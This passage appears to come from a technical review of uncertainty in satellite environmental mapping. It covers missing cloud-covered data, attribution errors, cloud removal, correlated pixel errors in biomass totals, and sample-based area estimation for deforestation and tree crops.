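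Zaffran and colleagues prove that conformal prediction keeps its average coverage on filled-in data, whatever causes the gaps, if the calibration and new examples are exchangeable and the imputation treats them all alike. But coverage can still be poor for particular gaps, just as it can for particular kinds of forest. If clouds remove the July observation from a fifth of the pixels, an interval of 5.6 m either side of the prediction contains about 90% of all the heights but only 74% of those for the cloudy pixels.

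Calibrating each pattern of gaps separately is impractical, because 12 monthly images that may each be clear or cloudy can produce 4,096 patterns. Zaffran and colleagues instead hide inputs in the calibration data to match the gaps in the new case. If July is missing for a new pixel, they hide July in the calibration pixels and set the interval from the resulting errors. This gives the intended coverage for each pattern, but the proof requires the gaps to be unrelated to the data.

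Researchers disagree about whether newer methods still require gaps in the data to be completely random. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, combine multiple imputation with reweighted calibration errors and say that their coverage guarantee holds for all kinds of missing data. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) objects that one of their basic assumptions still requires some of the gaps to be completely random. A mapmaker should therefore test coverage on real cloud gaps instead of relying on the guarantee.

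### How a filled-in value distorts explanations

Imputation can also make an unknown input look unimportant. Suppose the mapmaker fills in a cloudy July with the dataset average and uses the same average as the baseline for the explanation. The input's value $x_i$ then equals its baseline $x_i'$, so switching from one to the other never changes the output:

$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)=0\quad\text{for every set }S.$$

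The Shapley value is an average of these differences, so it is zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i-x_i'$, which is zero, so its attribution is also zero. The forester sees a blank July on the attribution map whether the network hardly uses July or depends on it more than any other month.

In the example above, a July reflectance 0.04 above the average would have received a credit of +4 m, and one 0.04 below the average would have received −4 m. Drawing plausible July values and attributing the prediction for each would give an average credit close to zero, with a standard deviation of 4 m. Showing that spread, or hatching the missing dates on the attribution map, would help readers distinguish dates whose effect is unknown from dates that are unimportant.

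The error grows when researchers average attributions over a whole map. If July is cloudy for 60% of the pixels and has an average absolute attribution of 4 m where it is clear, its overall importance is only 1.6 m. A month with less cloud and an average attribution of 2 m could rank above it. Researchers can avoid this by averaging only over pixels where the input was observed, although those pixels may differ from the cloudy ones.

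With more elaborate imputation, a standard attribution assigns credit to the wrong dates instead of removing it. Suppose a missing July value is filled with the average of June and August, and the network's prediction rises by 4 m for each unit increase in the July value. A standard attribution assigns all 4 m to July, although the satellite recorded nothing that month. Treating the imputation as part of the model assigns 2 m each to June and August, which supplied the information.

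Training with missing inputs also helps with explanations, because occlusion tests remove inputs too. In the crop-type test by Mena and colleagues, an ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.66 with all four sources and 0.23 when they set everything except the optical data to zero. The score of a similar network trained on all combinations of sources fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. Most of the ordinary network's drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar zeros rather than from the lack of radar, weather and topography data. The comparison is imperfect, because the two networks may use the sources differently, and the result for one does not explain the other.

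Replacing a source with real data from another scene also avoids giving the network unfamiliar zeros. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with UniCR, a network that reconstructs the ground under cloud, in *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal*. Radar from the wrong scene raised the error by about 29%. They also ranked small patches of radar by how much replacing each one changed the output. Replacing the top-ranked patches reduced accuracy about three times as much as replacing random patches, which supports the ranking.

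However, radar from the wrong scene is misleading as well as uninformative. It may show a river where there is none, and the network may then map one. The test shows that the network relies on radar, but it probably overestimates how much accuracy the network would lose if the radar were absent.

### Why cloud gaps are not random

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and Zaffran and colleagues define them by what the chance of a gap depends on. When data are missing completely at random, the chance is unrelated to any of the inputs, which may be nearly true of a satellite failure within one region. When data are missing at random, the chance depends only on inputs that are still available, as when a weather record fully explains the cloud. In the third kind, the chance depends on the missing values themselves, as when smoke hides the fire that produces it.

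Many gaps in environmental data are related to the values that are missing. Rain clouds hide the floods that the rain causes, and persistent cloud covers many rainforests. If a mapmaker fills in a cloudy day from clear ones, a flooded field may get the reflectance of a dry field. Multiple imputation does not help if all its plausible values come from clear days.

A test that hides images at random can miss the most damaging cases. For example, a region might always be cloudy in its six wet-season months and always clear in the other six. Hiding each month with a probability of one half removes the same share of images on average, but it hides all six wet months in only 1 of 64 test cases. If rice grows only in the wet season, the real map must be made without any images of the crop, while nearly every test case includes at least one.

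*CBEN* (Stricker, Iwamura and Kise, 2026) pairs cloudy Sentinel-2 images with Sentinel-1 radar to test how real clouds affect land-cover classification in Europe. Networks trained on radar and clear optical images lost 23 to 33 percentage points of average precision on the cloudy images, even though clouds do not affect the radar. Adapting the networks to cloudy images during training raised their scores on cloudy test cases by 17 to 29 points.

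The experiment was possible because land cover changes slowly, so a label from a clear day is still correct on a cloudy one. Floods change too quickly for this, and Stricker and colleagues note that a popular flood dataset, Sen1Floods11, discarded its cloudy images. Testing a network on that dataset therefore doesn't show how well it works under cloud, when many people would use it.

Clouds also add false information. Stricker and colleagues point out that clouds can look like snow, and their shadows can look like water or burned land. A flood map might therefore show a lake where there is only a cloud's shadow. Stricker and colleagues also warn that artificial clouds do not match the way real ones occur, which limits what we can conclude from the artificial-cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

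### Dropping dates to estimate uncertainty

Temporal dropout hides random dates in a time series. Researchers first used it in training to prepare networks for cloudy dates. Miranda, Mena and Dengel (2025), in *An Analysis of Temporal Dropout in Earth Observation Time Series*, also use it during prediction. They run the network 20 times with different dates set to zero and use the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. They test two versions, one that hides each date with a probability of 30% and one in which the network learns how strongly to suppress the dates.

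The table compares both versions with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off neurons instead of dates. The calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence levels and observed coverage.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary dropout | Temporal dropout, 30% | Temporal dropout, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss crop yield | R² | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 2.21 | 2.14 | 2.23 |
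| Live fuel moisture | R² | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| | Calibration error | 2.43 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Fine-particle pollution | R² | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| | Calibration error | 1.17 | 2.92 | 2.15 |

The version with a learned dropout rate was slightly more accurate on two of the three datasets. Ordinary dropout had a lower calibration error on all three, although Miranda and colleagues claim that the learned version improves calibration compared with existing methods. The learned rate was also unstable, ranging from about 1% to 25% for Swiss crops depending on which part of the data they used for training.

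Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that none of the test series had real gaps. Even with real gaps, hiding more dates through temporal dropout would not show what the missing images contained. Suppose a height model depends only on the July image, and July is cloudy. Hiding June or August doesn't change the prediction, so the spread of predictions is zero, while the missing July image may leave the height uncertain by 4 m. Temporal dropout measures how sensitive a prediction is to the available dates, but estimating the uncertainty caused by a missing date requires plausible values for that date.

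### Removing clouds from the images

Cloud removal reconstructs the ground before the mapping starts. A simple physical model explains why some clouds are much easier to remove than others. *Physics-Guided VLM Priors for All-Cloud Removal* (2026) describes the recorded brightness $I$ of a pixel as

$$I=Jt+A(1-t),$$

where $J$ is the reflectance of the ground, $A$ is the brightness of the atmosphere and $t$ is the share of the ground's light that gets through. If $t$ and $A$ are known, one can solve for $J$, but any error in $I$ grows by a factor of $1/t$. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.02 when half the light gets through and 0.1 when a tenth does. Under thick cloud, $t$ is zero and the image contains nothing about the ground. The missing part then has to come from radar, from other dates or from what the network has learned about typical landscapes.

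UnCRtainTS (Ebel, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues, 2023) was the first network to estimate its own errors when removing clouds from satellite images. It combines three cloudy Sentinel-2 images with radar into one clear image and uses a Gaussian loss to predict a separate variance for each pixel and band. On test regions from around the world, the root-mean-square error was 0.051 on the scale of the images. When Ebel and colleagues grouped the pixels by predicted uncertainty, predicted and actual errors differed by 0.007 on average. Predicting one variance for all 13 bands tripled this calibration error.

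Radar mattered more for the uncertainty estimates than for the predicted images. Without it, an ensemble of five networks had almost the same root-mean-square error (0.048 instead of 0.049), but its calibration error rose from 0.002 to 0.014. Ebel and colleagues also report that discarding the most uncertain half of the images nearly halved the error. This result needs confirmation, because they describe ranking the images by calibration error, which can't be calculated without the true image.

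A predicted variance is useful only if the next model receives it. If a mapmaker feeds a reconstructed July image into a height model as if it were a satellite observation, the height estimates will not reflect the uncertainty in the reconstruction. Sampling several possible July images and running the height model on each would carry that uncertainty through. The variances from UnCRtainTS are not quite enough for this, because they do not describe how errors in different bands are related. A leftover shadow darkens red and near-infrared together and barely changes the vegetation index, whereas independent errors in the two bands can change it a lot.

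Newer networks produce better images. On a standard test with single cloudy images, UniCR's error was about 38% smaller than UnCRtainTS's. *UniTS* (2025) lost 0.85 decibels of accuracy when its radar input was replaced with zeros, which means its error grew by about 10%, but it still outperformed a version trained without radar.

Sharper images can contain more invented detail. Lu and colleagues compared the edges in 111 reconstructed images with those in clear reference images. About 32% of UniCR's edges were absent from the reference images, compared with 21 to 26% for three specialised networks. UniCR missed 35% of the real edges, compared with 39 to 47% for the others. An invented edge in a forest could look like a new logging track. UniCR does not output a variance with its image, so users get no warning of such edges, although running it several times from different random starts might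 reveal some.

A model can also be trained without filling the gaps first. *GeoNDC* (2026) uses only valid observations to fit a network that represents the images as a continuous function of place and time. This avoids the sudden jumps that can appear when a composite combines images from different dates. The network's values for cloudy dates are still estimates, so they need an uncertainty.

### Gaps hidden inside embeddings

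Users of published embeddings cannot see the gaps in the input data. For example, none of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers per pixel shows how many clear images were used to produce them. Google says in its dataset description that the embeddings generally overcome clouds and missing data, but that there are still some large-scale artefacts from satellite swaths and data availability. It describes these as minor offsets that generally do not significantly affect results.

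Whether an offset is minor depends on the model that uses it. Suppose a linear height model has weights $w$ with a combined length of 40 m, and a shortage of images shifts the embeddings by $\delta$, which has a length of 0.05. The predicted height changes by

$$w^\top\delta,$$

which is at most 40 × 0.05 = 2 m. This hardly matters for telling forest from grassland, but it could be as large as several years of tree growth.

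Missing data can especially distort comparisons between years. The loss of Sentinel-1B reduced the supply of radar images after 2021, so a difference between the 2021 and 2022 embeddings could be partly due to having fewer images rather than to changes on the ground. Google also regenerated the 2017 layer in November 2025 with additional Sentinel-1 data, so results for that year may depend on when a user downloaded the layer.

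A mapmaker can look for such artefacts by comparing embeddings over unchanged land, such as bare rock or undisturbed old forest. If the predicted height of the old forest jumps along the edge of a satellite's swath, or in the year a satellite failed, the data supply is the likely cause. The mapmaker can also use the original image archives to count the clear observations for each pixel, and publish the counts alongside the heights.

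## How do pixel errors affect regional totals and decisions?

Governments, carbon markets and scientists often use environmental maps to work out totals, such as the biomass of a country or the area of forest cleared in a year. Estimating the error of a total is much harder than adding up the pixels, because the error depends on how often pixels are wrong in the same direction. A map of pixel uncertainties does not contain this information, even if every interval is perfectly calibrated.

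### Why errors do not simply average out

A network that overestimates one pixel of old spruce forest will probably overestimate the next one too, because the same haze and the same gaps in the training data affect both. These errors add up in a regional total, whereas independent errors would largely cancel.

Suppose $n$ pixels have errors $e_i$ with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

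$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Big)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the average:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to a biomass map with $\sigma=50$ tonnes per hectare. If the pixels are 10 m wide, 10,000 of them cover 100 hectares.

| Correlation between pixel errors | Error of the average, 10,000 pixels | Error of the average, 1,000,000 pixels |
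|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 t/ha | 0.05 t/ha |
| 0.05 | 11.2 t/ha | 11.2 t/ha |
| 1 | 50 t/ha | 50 t/ha |

With a correlation of just 0.05, the error for 10,000 pixels is 22 times larger than if the errors were independent, and adding more pixels hardly reduces it. In practice, the correlation falls with distance. The formula still holds if $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs of pixels, so the error shrinks for regions much wider than the distance over which errors are correlated.

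Researchers often assume too much or too little correlation between pixel errors. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2025), in *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages*, criticise prominent studies that average the pixels' standard deviations, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 1. Other studies assume independence. In a simulation with correlated errors, enlarging the area from 100 to 129,600 km² reduced the variance of the average error by 91.6%, so its standard deviation fell to 29% of its original value. When Wadoux and Heuvelink shuffled the same errors to make them independent, the variance fell by 99.9% and the standard deviation fell to about 3% of its original value.

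### Biomass in the Congo basin and New York

Even a very weak correlation between pixel errors can dominate the error of a large total. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, estimated the biomass of moist forests in the Congo basin from the inventory data of Ploton and colleagues. Their random forest estimate was 41.9 billion tonnes, with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion, or 4%. The map has well over a million pixels, so if their errors were independent, the uncertainty would be only about 0.02%.

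Nearly all of the 4% must come from a correlation that extends over roughly 2,200 km but accounts for only about 3% of the error variance. Wadoux and Heuvelink set the size of this component by hand when they fitted a curve to the errors, so the stated uncertainty depends heavily on a small number that is hard to estimate. They also fitted a second model, which adds up smooth curves for the different inputs and gave a total of 46.8 billion tonnes. The two totals differ by almost three times the random forest's standard deviation, although both models used the same data. Neither model's standard deviation includes the uncertainty about which model to use.

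The correlation between neighbouring pixels' errors matters more for small areas. Johnson, Domke and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to parcels*, calculated the uncertainty of average biomass for 2,224 land parcels in New York State, using a map with 30 m pixels. The errors of neighbouring pixels had a correlation of about 0.84, which fell to zero at about 1 km. Ignoring the correlation lowered the total variance by 38% to 81%, depending on parcel size, which would make the standard errors 21% to 56% too small.

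The results also suggest where to spend money to reduce uncertainty. For parcels up to about 1,000 hectares, the largest source of uncertainty was model error, so Johnson and colleagues recommend improving the model. For larger parcels, it was the limited sample of training plots, which more fieldwork would expand.

Landowners cannot easily repeat these calculations, so the team also fitted a formula that estimates a parcel's standard error from its area, perimeter, average biomass and forest cover. The formula reproduced the team's standard errors with an R² of 0.93, but this does not test whether those standard errors match the real errors in parcel averages.

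### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

For land cover and deforestation, the main problem is bias. Suppose a network detects 80% of cleared land and wrongly flags 2% of other land as cleared. The table shows the map it would produce in two regions.

| | Region with little clearing | Region with much clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Truly cleared | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Cleared and flagged | 1.6% | 16.0% |
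| Wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Total flagged on the map | 3.6% | 17.6% |
| Share of flagged pixels that are wrong | 55% | 9% |

In the first region, the map is nearly 98% accurate but overstates the cleared area by almost 80%. In the second, the same network understates the cleared area. Mapping more pixels does not correct this bias, because the missed and false pixels stay in the same proportion. Counting pixels gives the right area only if the numbers of missed and false pixels happen to be equal. Sialelli and colleagues report that, for this reason, land-cover researchers now discourage it.

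### Estimating area from a random sample

The standard remedy is again a probability sample, though places may have different chances of selection as long as these are known and above zero. Experts determine the true class at each selected point, and the map serves only to divide the region into parts, called strata. If stratum $h$ has mapped area $A_h$, and a share $\hat p_h$ of its sample points truly belongs to the class, the estimated area of the class is

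$$\hat A=\sum_h A_h\,\hat p_h.$$

Suppose experts check 500 random points on flagged land in the first region and 500 on the rest. They find 225 cleared points on the flagged land and 2 elsewhere. The estimated cleared share of the region is 3.56% × 0.45 + 96.44% × 0.004, or about 2.0%, which matches the true share. Its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 random points spread over the whole region without a map. Statisticians call this design-based estimation because the uncertainty comes from the random choice of points rather than from a model of the map's errors.

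In *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a deep-network map of orchards, coffee, oil palm and other tree crops. They used very detailed satellite images to label 3,861 random points, including some in a strip around the mapped tree crops, where the map was most likely to have missed some. In countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land, the estimated tree crop area was 9.91 ± 2.08 million hectares, compared with 7.87 million on the map.

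The network found 87% of tree-crop pixels in the project's own test images, but only 66% when measured with the random sample. The test images came partly from places already known to have tree crops, which may explain some of the difference.

Rare classes are hard to estimate even with a good sample. Outside the mapped tree crops and the strip around them, only 4 of 1,732 sample points were tree crops. This land covers 1.8 billion hectares, so each point represents about a million hectares, and a single labelling mistake could noticeably change the estimated total.

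Jiang and colleagues therefore multiplied the mapped areas in countries with few tree crops by 1.26, the ratio of adjusted to mapped area in the other countries, instead of adjusting them directly. This gave a total of 10.99 million hectares for the continent. This step is weaker than the rest because the right ratio depends on how common the class is, as the two invented regions show.

### Prediction-powered inference

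Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample to correct other statistics calculated from a map. For an average, it adds the mean error at the $n$ sample sites to the average of all $N$ map values:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

Suppose a map's average biomass is 120 tonnes per hectare, but its values are on average 10 tonnes higher than the reference values at 400 random plots. The corrected average is 110 tonnes. If biomass varies between plots with a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, the plots alone would give a standard error of 5 tonnes. If the map's errors have a standard deviation of 50 tonnes, the corrected average has a standard error of about 2.5 tonnes. Matching that without the map would take 1,600 plots.

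Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, used the method to study relationships, such as how forest cover changes with elevation. They fitted each relationship to the whole map, to the map values at the sample sites and to the reference values at those sites. The difference between the last two fits corrects the first:

$$\hat\beta=\hat\gamma_{\text{map}}+(\hat\beta_{\text{sample}}-\hat\gamma_{\text{sample}}),$$

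where $\hat\beta_{\text{sample}}$ comes from the reference values and both $\hat\gamma$ terms come from the map. A refined version gives the map less weight if it is poor.

In two US examples where the correct answers were known, relationships calculated from maps alone had errors ranging from −19% to +64%. Across four examples, adding the map to the reference data had the same effect as multiplying the number of reference points by 1.2 to 16.7, depending on the relationship.

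Nearly a million pixels sampled from a map of the Brazilian Amazon seemed to show that deforestation was less likely farther from rivers. When Lu and colleagues corrected the estimate with 1,386 reference points, the interval around it included zero, so there may be no such relationship.

A map with a high accuracy score can still bias the estimates made from it. In a simulation, Lu and colleagues compressed the high values of a population map, much as saturation compresses the heights of tall trees on a height map. The altered map still had an R² of 0.92, but treating it as exact nearly doubled the estimated effect of population on forest cover.

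The method requires reference points that are a probability sample of the region and were not used to train the network. Its intervals do not account for spatial autocorrelation, although Lu and colleagues expect this to matter little when the sample sites are far apart.

### When no random sample exists

Whether a random sample is feasible depends largely on what the map shows. Experts can identify cleared land or orchards at randomly chosen locations from a screen, but measuring biomass requires people to reach the trees. Wadoux and Heuvelink note that no probability sample of biomass exists for the Congo basin, so they had to model the correlation between errors.

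Modelling the correlation between pixel errors requires reference data dense enough to compare errors at many distances, and most mapping projects lack them. Johnson and colleagues had at most one field plot per 2,400 hectares, so they measured the correlation against a more accurate lidar-based map, which has errors of its own. Sialelli and colleagues recommend measuring it in at least a few ecologically different regions to get an approximate bound. Wadoux and Heuvelink note that the uncertainty for a whole study area cannot be tested statistically, because there is only one true total to compare it with.

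Modeling correlated errors does not correct bias in mapped areas. If a map shows 3.6% of land as cleared, nobody can tell without reference data whether the true share is 2% or 5%. Comparing totals from several models, as with the two Congo estimates, reveals only part of the uncertainty.

### What official users ask for

Official requirements increasingly mention uncertainty, but they apply to different stages of the work. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites sets standards for Analysis Ready Data, which providers have already calibrated and aligned. Cherif and colleagues report that reporting uncertainties is now a goal of these standards. This helps with the input images, but mapmakers still have to work out how errors in those images affect the network's output.

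The Global Climate Observing System sets resolution and accuracy requirements for essential climate variables. Gou and colleagues report that, for most of these variables, current observing systems do not meet even the intermediate level of the requirements. Climate modellers also need an uncertainty for each observation when they combine observations with a model, because the uncertainty determines how much weight the observation should get.

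Greenhouse gas inventories need the uncertainty of a total, so a layer of pixel uncertainties could meet a climate modeller's needs and still be insufficient for a national carbon inventory. Johnson and colleagues cite international rules that require countries to report emissions and removals with confidence intervals and to reduce the uncertainties as far as possible. Cherif and colleagues cite a 2024 European Commission report that names uncertainty estimates as a quantitative requirement for several EU environmental and agricultural policies on land.

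### What current products publish

Three current products come with very different information about uncertainty. The European Space Agency (ESA) provides a standard deviation for every pixel of its global biomass maps, whose seventh version covers 18 years between 2005 and 2024. It also publishes maps of biomass change, each with a standard deviation and a quality flag. The coarser-resolution versions of the maps have standard errors calculated for the larger pixels. ESA's *End to End ECV Uncertainty Budget* includes an analysis of how errors are correlated, which most mapmakers leave out. The project's validation is in separate documents, including a June 2025 validation and intercomparison report for version 6 listed in ESA's *Key Documents*.

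CEOS's *CCI Biomass* nevertheless advises users to be "extremely cautious" when measuring change with these maps and to validate any changes before analysing them further. Some pixels are labelled "improbable change", which means the mapped change may be unrealistic.

ECHOSAT, the yearly global height map, has no uncertainty layer, and its developers evaluated it on their own test set. WorldCereal publishes a confidence score for each pixel, based on the probability of the predicted class. Sialelli and colleagues report that, according to WorldCereal's documentation, this score "does not reflect actual accuracy". However, the WorldCereal team checked its cropland map against a separate probability sample, so users have better evidence about the map as a whole than about any particular field.

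### Have published uncertainties changed decisions?

Uncertainty could easily decide whether a forest carbon project gets paid. Suppose a project's maps show a gain of 12 tonnes per hectare between two years, and each year's average has a standard deviation of 11.2 tonnes, as in the first example. If the errors of the two years have correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the change is

$$11.2\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

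With $r=0.9$, this is 5 tonnes, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 22 tonnes. With $r=0$, it is 15.8 tonnes, and the interval runs from −19 to 43 tonnes, so the forest may have lost biomass. Sialelli and colleagues explain that errors partly cancel if both maps come from the same model and inputs, but cancel much less if the sensor or the model changes. A buyer who knew only the uncertainty of each year's map could not tell these cases apart.

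Errors in forest maps can also affect individual farmers. The EU's deforestation regulation bars certain products from land deforested after 2020. Companies cannot prove compliance with maps alone, but maps help them judge where the risk is high. Jiang and colleagues compared their tree-crop map with the European Commission's forest map for 2020. The first version of the Commission's map misclassified 43% of their reference points, the second version 10%, and their own map 4%. The sample deliberately included many points on mapped tree crops, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole continent.

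The second version still shows 3.27 million hectares of the mapped tree crops as forest. Many of the remaining disagreements are in places with small farms, such as Colombian coffee plots under shade trees. If a farmer there replaces old trees, a monitoring system could wrongly flag this as deforestation.

Overlaying a tree-crop map on a forest-loss map can exaggerate deforestation in the same way. About 23% of the mapped tree-crop area overlaps with forest loss recorded since 2000. Jiang and colleagues checked a random sample of this overlap against older images and found that 36% of the cases were forest converted to tree crops and 35% were replanting or management on existing plantations. At that rate, confirmed conversion would account for about 8% of the mapped tree-crop area.

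None of these studies documents an official, buyer or landowner who decided differently because of a published uncertainty, and user studies of explanations for satellite maps are rare. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because it shows only that accounting for map errors can change a scientific conclusion. A carbon registry could test whether uncertainty changes decisions by showing some reviewers only the estimated gains and others the gains with their intervals, then comparing which projects each group approves.
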